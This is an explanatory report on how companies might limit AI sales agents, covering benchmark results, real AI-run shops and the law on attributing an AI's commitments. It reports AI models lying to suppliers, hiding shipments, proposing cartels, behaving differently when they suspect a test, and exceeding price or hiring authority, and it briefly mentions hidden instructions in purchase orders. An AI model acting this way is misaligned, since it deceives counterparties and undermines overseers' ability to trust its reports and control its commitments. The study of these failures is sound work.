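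Under that rule, Calder could cancel a sale at $750, which is 25 per cent below the $1,000 list price. A sale at $820 would stand, even though it is below Calder's floor of $840. Calder would still make $120 per pump and wouldn't have to reveal the floor. Brant would get the same protection if its own system agreed to pay $1,250. The contract could require the company that cancels to pay the other a fixed amount, both to compensate it for its trouble and to stop either side from using the rule whenever it regretted a deal.

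Calder's daily cap already resembles a broker's capital limit. Knight's experience suggests testing whether the cap actually blocks orders, as well as whether the amount is right. Calder could run a copy of its system with a $20,000 cap, send it two $18,000 orders and see whether it refuses the second.

A stop switch is also worth copying, but Calder's would need to withdraw offers as well as shut down the AI system. A trading firm that cancels its unfilled orders has no open offers left. When Calder switches off its system, twenty quotations may still be in customers' inboxes, and customers can accept any that are true offers until Calder sends a withdrawal for each one. The sales manager should be able to use the switch without first finding out what went wrong, and nobody should install or remove code until the system is offline.

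### Where the comparison fails

Few goods have a reference price comparable to the last sale price on a stock market. Fuel, grain and some kinds of freight have published market prices, but a used car does not. BMW Toronto's chatbot offered Giacomelli about 36 per cent more than the C$20,000 the dealer later proposed. That gap is far beyond any of Nasdaq's thresholds for a single share, but the C$20,000 was the dealer's own figure. If a company could use its own valuation as the reference price, it could have almost any bad bargain treated as an error. Calder's list price has the same weakness unless the buyer holds a dated copy.

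Exchanges also have a common rulebook. Both sides of a Nasdaq trade are members or trade through members, so they have accepted Nasdaq's power to cancel trades. A Nasdaq official with no stake in the trade makes the decision. A farmer who buys a pump through Calder's website has agreed to nothing similar. Calder could put a cancellation rule in its standard terms, but it would have to draw the farmer's attention to the rule, which Quoine failed to do with its own policy. A consumer could also challenge a rule that let the seller decide what counted as an error.

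Shares are standard products, so checking the price and quantity of an order catches most of what can go wrong. Those checks would not catch an AI system agreeing to pay for a customer's legal claims. Exchanges also decide quickly whether to cancel a mistaken trade, generally before any shares or money have changed hands. In other commercial dealings, a pump sold at the wrong price may already be installed at a farmer's well when someone notices the mistake, and a repair can't be returned.

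The case for making limits compulsory is also weaker in ordinary commerce. The SEC found that in 37 of the stocks affected by Knight's error, prices moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Other investors bought and sold at those distorted prices. But if Calder sells twenty pumps too cheaply, it bears most of the loss itself, so it already has a reason to prevent the error. The case would be stronger if hundreds of sellers rented the same AI system and it misquoted prices for all of them at the same time.

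## How well AI systems keep to commercial limits

How much Calder needs its price floor, caps and referrals depends on how often an AI system would break the limits without them. Its referral threshold is based on an assumed rate of one faulty order in 200. Researchers have measured similar rates in simulated negotiations, and a few companies have let AI systems run small real shops. Most of these tests score profit or completed tasks, so readers have to find the breaches in the results themselves.

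### A simulated year of trading

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and deals with customers. Its score is its bank balance at the end.

In September 2026 Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 six times each on their own, then had them compete in four shared games. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 in the solo runs, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Opus 5.5 $9,235. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three lied to suppliers. It counts a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested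 and failed to get. The rival matched the false price.

Calder's authority table would not catch this, because it covers only the terms the system agrees to, not what the system writes to get them. If Calder's system bought pump parts cheaply by inventing a competing quotation, the price, quantity and term could all be within its limits. But the supplier would have agreed because of a false statement, and in many countries the supplier could undo the contract or claim damages. Calder would also have to screen outgoing messages for claims about other companies' prices.

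GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to withdraw and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most customers' refund requests. Opus 5.5 was clearly less willing to fix prices than Opus 5. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its shared games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

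TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that a simulation doesn't prove a model would behave the same way in a live business. The test rewards only money, but a real company would normally also tell its system to be honest. The model may also realise that nothing is at stake. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) ("AI runs a vending machine for a year, Claude guesses it is in an exam and comes 12th") relayed Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will treat Calder's customers. It may also behave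 badly partly because the situation looks like a game.

### Refund and booking rules

The tau-bench family of tests comes closer to ordinary customer service. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task gives a simulated customer an identity, a history and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The AI system must help the customer while following written rules on matters such as refunds and change fees. The original test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *CAST* (2026). Its successor, tau2-bench, adds telecoms. Some of its tasks require the system to refuse a request, and others require it to make the correct change, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026). A combined score can hide a serious weakness, because a system that refused everything would pass all the refusal tasks. Calder should ask a vendor for separate scores on the two kinds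 of task.

An evaluation should also measure how often the system gets every one of several attempts right, because a vendor could truthfully advertise very different success rates from the same results. Suppose a system handles the same refund request eight times and gets it right six times, a success rate of 75 per cent. If we pick four of those eight attempts at random, the chance that all four are right is about 21 per cent, and the chance that at least one is right is 100 per cent, since there were only two failures.

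Tau-bench reports the strictest of them, called pass^k. For *c* successes in *n* attempts at a task, it is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over all tasks, where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *c*. In the example, that is 15 ÷ 70. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the measure as testing whether a system behaves consistently over repeated trials. It suits Calder, whose system will receive the same kinds of request every day.

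In the airline test by Kang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extra checks completed 72 per cent of tasks in all four attempts, so its average success rate on a single attempt was between 72 and 92 per cent. It would be 72 per cent if each task always succeeded or always failed, and 92 per cent if every task had the same chance of failure. Calder would much prefer the first pattern, because it could find the kinds of request that always fail and send them to a person, which it can't do with random errors.

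When tau-bench appeared in 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. Those results are dated, and comparable scores for late-2026 models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra do not appear to be public. The closest recent figure is Claude Sonnet 5's violation rate of 13 to 15 per cent in *AgentPolicyForge*.

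A system could get a perfect score on the original tau-bench and still make commitments it shouldn't, because the benchmark compares the final state of a database with the correct one. If a system wrote "I'll refund you $200" but never recorded a refund, the database could still be correct, although the customer would have a written promise. Tau2-bench reduces this problem by also checking statements about the conversation.

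Scoring compliance with a policy is also hard. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) points out that small ambiguities in a rule can change whether a conversation counts as a success. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several automatic ways of judging tau2-bench conversations with human judgments. On policy compliance, the automatic methods' scores for agreement with humans ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, while labelling every conversation compliant would have scored 0.688. Giving the strongest AI judge the policy document lowered its score to 0.460. The human judges didn't agree very well with each other either, and their labels converged only when the researchers told them to consider outcomes alone.

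A measured violation rate of 13 per cent may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what the policy means. This is less of a problem for Calder with a floor of $840 than with a rule that staff may make "reasonable" exceptions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* recommends turning each policy clause into a condition that a program can check, and Calder would enforce the clause in the same way.

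Salesforce researchers built *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a test of sales work that includes checking whether a quotation complies with a company's prices and discount rules. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) reproduces a sample question in which the system receives a quotation's number and must name the company rule that the quotation breaks. Leading models in 2025 completed about 58 per cent of CRMArena-Pro's tasks when they received the whole request at once, but only about 35 per cent when they had to ask for details over a conversation. Those figures cover many kinds of task besides checking quotations, and late-2026 models would probably do much better. The quotation task also tests reviewing rather than selling, and a model that spots a forbidden discount in someone else's quotation could still grant one when a customer pleads for it.

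### Shops with real customers

Real customers plead, joke and cheat in ways simulated customers may not. In 2026 Andon Labs put AI systems in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

Luna, an AI system managing a shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

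Mona, an AI system running on Google's Gemini, managed a café with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, citing the Associated Press, reports that within about a month Mona had spent over $16,000 and the café had taken in $5,700. Setting up a café is expensive, so the gap alone doesn't prove much. But Mona had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that old orders had dropped out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, leaving it with no record of having placed them.

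Mona never exceeded its budget in that account, so a cap on total spending would have allowed every glove purchase. A check on repeat orders might have stopped some of them.

These businesses are too few to give a failure rate. Andon Labs' vending machines have served more people, but the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers only seven machines, six models, about 500 customers and $14,000 in sales. A trial of that size can't establish which of the six models is safest, but it can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to simulate.

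### Project Vend

The best-documented of these trials took place in Anthropic's offices. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for about a month under the name Claudius. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, on Slack.

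Customers talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it let others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When metal cubes became popular in the office, it quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the shop's steepest fall in value. It also passed up easy profits, such as an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

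Anthropic reports that an employee asked Claudius why it gave staff 25 per cent off when staff were 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A company that corrects its chatbot in conversation shouldn't assume from a sensible reply that the chatbot's behaviour has changed.

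For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gave Claudius customer records, better web research and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering anything. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a human had to approve each purchase.

Anthropic also added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item rather than part of it. Cash rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become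 profitable despite Cash.

A manager who tracked only discounts would have judged the result a great success. Calder's authority table has a similar gap. It sets a floor on what Calder receives for each pump at the time of sale but doesn't limit later refunds or credits. If Calder's system sold a pump at $900 and later credited the buyer $100, Calder would have kept $800. The floor should also apply to later concessions.

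Procedures worked better than the AI manager. Anthropic instructed Claudius to check an item's price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared during the second phase. But Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and its employees were growing tired of pestering Claudius for deals, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the procedures.

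Claudius remained easy to lead into unusual commitments. One employee proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January. Cash was enthusiastic and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the difference, and if it fell, the customer would. A $500 limit on contract value would have allowed this contract, but the shop's potential loss was unlimited. At a market price of $2.65 a pound, it would have owed $800. The contract would also have broken a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures. Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed this out. Separately, Claudius offered someone $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire and the wage was below California's legal minimum.

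Anthropic then lent the system to journalists at the Wall Street Journal. According to Slashdot, they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. The system's improvement with friendly customers had not carried over to people trying to exploit it, and a seller on the open internet will deal with both.

### Markets with AI systems on both sides

In December 2025 Anthropic let AI systems trade employees' possessions with each other. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees each received $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude then wrote the advertisements, haggled and closed the deals without going back to them for approval. In the run whose deals were to be honored, the systems made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

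Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, it randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku. Telling a system to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction.

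The employees hardly noticed this. On a seven-point fairness scale where four meant balanced, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. A sales manager at Calder who reads a week of contracts might also fail to notice that a cheaper model is giving away money on each one, and would have to compare the models on similar deals to find out.

The main findings concern prices and satisfaction, but the published conversations include some lapses relevant to limits. One system looking for a bicycle advertised that it had "up to $100" to spend. This did little harm because everyone had received the same sum, but it would be costly for a company with a secret budget. Another system bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which a signed mandate for one snowboard under $100 would have allowed.

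The trial's sample is also too small to estimate the rate of rare errors precisely. Even if none of the 186 deals had broken an instruction, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a company making 600 deals a day would have nearly ten breaches daily.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulates a larger market in which AI systems representing customers search for businesses, question the businesses' own systems, and buy from them. The leading models of the time came close to the best possible results for customers, but only when the search returned the right businesses. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A purchase made this way can be a poor one even if it stays within the buyer's budget. The preference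 for first proposals also puts pressure on sellers to skip human review, since a two-minute check could lose the sale.

### The claim that one purchase in ten breaks the budget

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin cites a study in which AI systems shopping for a mobile phone exceeded the user's maximum budget 10 per cent of the time, and nearly 20 per cent of the time with a mid-range budget. The firm doesn't name the study, but the other details match *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), whose results are narrower than the firm's summary.

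Zhu and colleagues had AI buyers negotiate with AI sellers over 50 products, drawn from a list of cars, electronics and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Buyers were instructed not to exceed their budget, and sellers not to sell below cost. Each product was negotiated under five different budgets, ranging from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below cost. Each of the nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. The table gives the share of negotiations in which each model broke its limit.

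| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The nine models exceeded their budgets in an average of 3.7 per cent of cases, and only the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, did so in more than 10 per cent. The paper's text also puts GPT-3.5 above 10 per cent, but the paper's own figures contradict this. The figure of nearly 20 per cent may also come from Qwen2.5-7B. No model overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price, so all of that model's breaches occurred at the three lower budgets, where its rate works out at 19.6 per cent.

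The column on selling below cost is more useful to Calder, because the sellers were in the same position as a chatbot with a minimum price in its prompt. The o4-mini model broke the rule least often. It sold below cost only when the buyer's budget was below cost, and then in about 1.5 per cent of negotiations. At that rate, if a thousand customers insisted on paying less than a pump costs to make, the system would sell one to about fifteen of them.

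The true breach rates may be higher because of how the researchers measured prices. They used GPT-4o to extract the price from each message and told it to ignore extras. In one example from their instructions, an offer of $22,900 that included a $3,000 warranty was to be recorded as $22,900. A seller could therefore give away its whole margin in extras without this being counted as a breach.

Some buyers also paid more than the retail price, typically when they had the largest budget. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked for the budget early, the buyer revealed it despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid. But buyers in general bargained less when they had more to spend, and the average discount differed by nearly nine percentage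 points between budgets. A company that gives its purchasing system a generous limit to avoid referrals may pay higher prices as a result. Some weaker models kept haggling after the seller had named its final price, until the test ended at 30 rounds.

### Automated negotiation with suppliers

Field results from purchasing are either older or come from vendors. In 2022, Van Hoek and colleagues described Walmart's first pilot of negotiation software in *Harvard Business Review*. The software reached agreement with 64 per cent of the 89 suppliers it negotiated with, against a target of 20 per cent. It followed prepared scripts and had much less freedom to improvise than a modern language model, so the pilot is better evidence that suppliers will bargain with a machine than that today's systems keep to their limits.

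Pactum more recently reported over 2,500 autonomous negotiations at Honeywell, which shows that a large company trusts the software enough to keep using it. To judge the risk, a buyer would need to know how many agreements exceeded the software's authority and how many a person later corrected. Vendors have little reason to volunteer those numbers, but a buyer can ask for them before signing.

### Which failures have shrunk

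Newer models are better at obeying a single explicit numerical limit. The strongest models in the 2025 negotiations broke their price limits far less often than GPT-3.5, and Claudius sold at a loss less often once it ran on a newer model and had access to its costs. The remaining breach rates of roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent are too high for a company with thousands of customers, though a price check outside the model can catch most of these breaches cheaply.

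Models have improved less at keeping to limits that depend on memory or on resisting pressure. Claudius went back to its discount codes, and more than a year later the San Francisco manager forgot its own policy. Persuasion still worked on Claudius in its second phase, and no public trial has yet tested late-2026 models with customers as hostile as the Wall Street Journal's reporters.

Dishonesty towards suppliers doesn't follow a steady trend across models. GPT-6 Astra never lied in Andon Labs' simulation, but GPT-6 Sol, which costs about an eighth as much to run, was the first GPT model the company had caught lying. A vendor could switch Calder from one to the other to save money, and the prices on its quotations might look the same. Calder therefore has good reason to keep its rule that a system's authority lapses when the model changes, and to include some dealings with suppliers in the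 tests that restore that authority.

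## How far AI systems should be allowed to bind a company

Even the best models sometimes break a price limit, so Calder's system may sell pumps too cheaply. If it does, courts applying present law would usually make Calder bear the loss, unless the buyer knew of the error or should have noticed it. Lawyers and policy writers disagree about whether that rule is right, and some would not let software make certain deals at all.

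### Leaving the loss with the company

Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. An AI system has no intentions in the human sense, so a company might escape those rules by giving an employee's work to software. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes closing this gap with objective standards, which ask what a reasonable person would have done or understood. Under these standards, a company couldn't escape a contract by saying it didn't know what its system was agreeing to.

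They argue that a company should pay for the risks it creates, so that it takes them into account when designing a system and deciding whether to use one at all. They also explain that the law sometimes excuses people who meant no harm because a stricter rule could frighten people out of valuable acts, such as criticising a politician. Software has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened, but a stricter rule could still frighten a company that is deciding whether to use it.

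Ayres and Balkin would judge some harms by negligence and others by strict liability. Their main principle is that replacing a person with a machine shouldn't reduce a company's duties, but they don't make the company bear everything its system does. TinyFish, a company that builds AI systems for the web, therefore overstates their position when it calls it "the hardest line on allocation". Under the same principle, Calder should keep any excuse it would have had if a salesperson had made the offer, such as the buyer's knowledge that the price was a mistake.

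The main practical objection, raised in *Law at the Speed of AI*, is that strict liability could deter companies from using AI systems if they can't manage or insure the risk. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, says in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) that legal uncertainty can itself make insurance harder to obtain. But liability for contracts is easier to limit than liability for accidents. Calder can cap the size and number of its system's sales, whereas the maker of a household robot can't cap the injuries the robot might cause. The objection is stronger for a small shop that rents a ready-made chatbot with no caps.

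The company also may not have chosen the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that employees in most organisations now use such systems without approval. Suppose a Calder salesperson secretly connects one to the sales inbox and it offers Brant Farms a discount. The offer comes from Calder's email address, so Brant has no way of knowing that Calder didn't choose the system. Calder should probably still bear the loss, because it controls the inbox.

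### Excusing what nobody could foresee

In 1999 a working group proposed a softer rule to the drafters of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. According to TinyFish, its memorandum would have treated a system's operations as the user's acts but given the user a defence if the system lacked authority, malfunctioned, was hijacked or operated unpredictably. The final act does not list these defences. According to its official comment, the user's intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. The comment also anticipates software that acts autonomously, but leaves courts to deal with it.

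The case for these defences is that holding a company to what its software agreed seems fairest when somebody chose the outcome. If Brant programs its software to order pumps whenever stock falls below ten, each order carries out Brant's decision. In Calder's case, nobody at the company decided to sell at $750.

The hijacking defence is the easiest to justify, at least against the hijacker. If a buyer makes Calder's system cut the price by hiding an instruction in a purchase order, the buyer shouldn't profit from it. The defence is harder to justify if a stranger tampers with the system and an innocent buyer then orders at the lower price. One of two blameless companies must bear the loss, and a reason for it to be Calder is that Calder was in a better position to secure its system.

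Unpredictability is a much weaker excuse. The Law Commission says that negligence law asks whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if nobody could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. The result may be that "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". Anyone could predict that Calder's system would sometimes quote too little, even though nobody could predict that it would offer Brant $750 on a particular Tuesday. The defence would also favour companies that had done the least testing of their systems.

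A defender of this position could argue instead that whether a company is bound should depend on the care it took, rather than on what it could foresee. As the Law Commission notes, someone who took all reasonable precautions isn't negligent, even if the harm was foreseeable. This standard suits accidents better than sales, because Brant can't inspect Calder's tests before it orders, and it loses the same bargain whether Calder tested well or badly.

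TinyFish also mentions a view that tort law may suit bargaining by unpredictable systems better than contract law. Under tort law, the company would compensate the buyer for losses caused by relying on the offer, which usually costs less than honouring the bargain.

### Reserving some deals for people

*Delegating to Machines*, a slide presentation, asks whether certain actions should always require a human. Its list includes forming contracts, making financial commitments, waiving legal rights and accepting arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private tribunal instead of a court. The editor of Canadian Auto Dealer called for human approval of binding offers to buy cars.

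*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, advises payment providers and merchants to set limits by amount and require approval for higher-risk transactions. These controls are more practical than a ban on software forming contracts, which would end automated ordering.

A person who must approve a commitment may notice a problem that no programmed rule covers, and their approval is also evidence that the company meant to agree. But reviewers miss errors, and the Law Commission notes that people monitor a system less closely as it improves.

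In *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, Clemens objects that rules written for human buyers will slow useful trade. Purchasing requirements in healthcare, food and financial services, for example, assume that a person authorised each transaction. Clemens writes for a technology-policy think tank and wants regulators to update such rules.

If skipping a compulsory human check made a contract void, Brant could lose a purchase over an omission by Calder that it couldn't see. Calder could also skip the check deliberately, then keep the sales that turned out well and disown the rest. It would be safer to fine Calder and leave the contract in force, or to require something the buyer can see, such as a named person's signature. English law already requires signed writing for land sales and guarantees, so there is precedent for a similar rule covering a few large or unusual deals.

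### Giving AI systems a legal status

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The Law Commission ended its July 2025 paper by discussing whether some AI systems should have this status. It listed three possible benefits: filling gaps in liability, encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability, and giving the systems themselves a reason to avoid harm. However, developers could use their systems to shield themselves from liability, and suing a system would be pointless unless it had money of its own.

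The commission did not recommend legal personality or any other reform. It called the option "perhaps radical" and doubted that any current system was advanced enough for it. It also left open which systems might qualify and what rights they would have. Most of its detailed examples concern injuries, crimes and public decisions, so they offer little guidance on a price quoted by mistake.

Powell would go further and recognise some systems as persons. In commerce, the best argument for this is probably that if a system were registered and had its own funds, buyers would know exactly whom they were dealing with and how much it could pay. Calder's losses would also have a known limit.

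But the buyers would bear any loss above that limit. Suppose Calder's system were a legal person with $50,000, and it owed buyers $240,000 for orders it couldn't fill. The buyers would share $50,000, while Calder might keep the profits it had already taken out. Kerr (1999) made this objection in *Spirits in the Material World*, arguing that treating the device as a person would free its user from liability. Calder can already limit its losses by running the system through a subsidiary, but it must then appoint directors and file accounts.

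The comparison with companies has another weakness. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers with legal personality have always acted through human officeholders. A court can question, punish or replace those people. An AI system would need a human officeholder too, and a buyer could then ask why the law hadn't made that person or their employer responsible instead.

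*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that attributing an AI system's conduct to people and companies achieves the practical aims of legal personality without granting it to the system. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, the paper separates the system's status, responsibility for the system, and its regulation and insurance. The argument for attribution is convincing for Calder's system, because Calder exists and can pay.

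It is harder to hold a company to an AI system's commitments when nobody admits to running the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an official register that lists each AI system as an object tied to at least one identified person or company. A cautious buyer could then refuse to deal with unregistered systems, and the law wouldn't have to treat any AI system as a person.

### The argument over new legislation

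In 2026, the American Arbitration Association, which provides private dispute resolution, published a paper by its president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce* (Vaughn, 2026) reported it as a warning that existing law is "fundamentally ill-equipped" for AI systems. The association's own summary, *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, is milder. It says that courts will have to use doctrines not designed for such systems, which will probably make outcomes "costly, fragmented, and unpredictable". It mainly asks the businesses building these systems to help create the missing legal infrastructure, rather than leave it to lawsuits and regulators.

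By June, the American Arbitration Association was stressing that much of the law already worked. Its *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* says that "contract law has long accommodated automated contracting" and identifies the problem as the lack of a reliable record of what two systems had agreed. Under the protocol, a buyer's system retrieves the terms before it commits, and the payment record includes a digital fingerprint of them. Each side keeps a copy of the terms, so either can later prove which version applied.

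The protocol also lets the parties choose how to resolve disputes, which could bring work to the American Arbitration Association, which sells arbitration. But the protocol would not settle most of the disputes described here, because a perfect record of a $750 offer doesn't establish whether Calder's system had authority to make it. The association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* acknowledges that the protocol doesn't solve problems of authority or mistakes by a model. Yet its *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists the limits of a system's authority among the four main issues for disputes.

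Those who think existing law is adequate also want some changes. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* describes the legal basis for electronic transactions as well established. Clemens expects existing laws to mostly apply and courts to fill in the details, but asks for two clarifications. First, Regulation E, the US rule on disputed electronic payments, doesn't make clear what happens when a consumer's AI system orders the wrong item. Second, executives of public companies must certify their financial controls and don't know whether an AI system's settings count as a control. Neither Clemens nor the arbitration association is asking for a new law of contract.

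The better argument for legislation is that waiting for court decisions has drawbacks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (October 2025) noted that courts had not yet applied common-law agency principles to autonomous AI systems. It expected merchants to block purchases by such systems until there was an accepted way to prove authorisation. TinyFish adds that the first case to reach a court may come from whoever can afford to sue, and may be very different from an ordinary sale. On a podcast described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), Hoffman observed that courts have always adapted to new technology one case at a time. The podcast did not settle whether this would be enough when one error could affect millions of transactions.

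FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* suggests that card networks and payment processors could allocate the risk through their own rules before courts or regulators do. Those rules would not help Brant when it buys pumps on 30 days' credit.

European legislators have done more about defective products than about bad deals made by AI systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes producers strictly liable for defects. EU countries had until December 2026 to adopt it. The directive covers injury and some damage to property and data, but not a company's lost profits, so it wouldn't compensate Calder for pumps it sold too cheaply. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

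A short statute would probably be enough for sales like Calder's. It could include a rule attributing a system's output to a person or company, as UNCITRAL's model law does, and another on whose knowledge counts when no person saw the deal. Courts could handle the rest with existing rules on offers and mistakes.

### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

One way to choose between these positions is to ask who can prevent the loss at the lowest cost. The Law Commission notes that product liability law partly follows this idea, placing responsibility on those best able to reduce harm and insure against it.

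Suppose Calder sends 10,000 quotations a year and fifty are too low, but not by enough for buyers to notice. A price check in code costs Calder $5,000 a year. If buyers bore the risk instead, careful ones would phone to confirm each price. At $5 a call, this could cost them $50,000, and Calder would have to answer the phone. It is cheaper to make Calder responsible. But if the system offers a $1,000 pump for $100, the buyer can spot the error without calling, so it makes sense to release Calder from the offer.

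If the law excused every company that takes reasonable care, companies would have less reason to choose a better system. Suppose Calder's AI system saves it $3 per quotation compared with using staff, but the errors that remain after sensible checks cost an average of $5 per quotation. If buyers bear that cost, Calder gains $3 per quotation and the buyers lose $5. If Calder bears it, Calder will go back to using staff or find a better system. This supports Ayres and Balkin's argument that liability should affect whether companies use AI at all.

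The software vendor may be able to fix some faults more cheaply than any seller. If 200 sellers rent the same system and a $100,000 repair would save each of them $2,000, the repair is worth $400,000 in total, but no single seller would pay for it. The vendor could recover the cost by charging each seller $500, but only if the sellers could tell that the repair worked. Otherwise, a vendor whose liability is capped at a year's fees may have little reason to make the repair. Buyers should still be able to claim from Calder, because they can identify it, but Calder needs to be able to recover a worthwhile amount from the vendor.

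### Buyers who hunt for errors

Strict attribution could reward buyers for looking for mistakes. Suppose one in 200 of Calder's quotations for twenty pumps mistakenly offers them at $750 each instead of $900. A buyer's software could request quotations until it got the lower price. This would take 200 requests on average, which would cost $20 at ten cents each, and would save the buyer $3,000. Because $750 is an ordinary price, Calder would struggle to prove from the price alone that the buyer knew it was a mistake.

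The law should address buyers who exploit errors, but it should not excuse a company from every unexpected price its AI system quotes. If a buyer's records show that it sent hundreds of identical requests and accepted the only low quote, a court could infer that it knew the quote was an error. Asking twice for a discount is ordinary haggling and does not support that inference.

Calder can also make the search unprofitable. If the pricing engine gives the same customer the same price until costs change, repeated requests achieve nothing. Even a limit of five quotations a day would make the average search take forty days.

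### What a quotation is worth if the seller can escape

Letting a company easily escape its AI system's commitments creates the opposite problem. Suppose Calder offers Brant pumps at $900 and a more reliable rival offers them at $910. If Calder cancels one sale in ten and Brant then has to pay $1,000 elsewhere, buying from Calder costs Brant $910 on average, which cancels out the discount. If Calder tends to cancel when market prices have risen to $1,100, the average is $920 and Brant should choose the rival.

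Buyers often can't tell which sellers cancel most, so they might distrust all quotations from AI systems. Careful sellers would then have to cut their prices to compensate.

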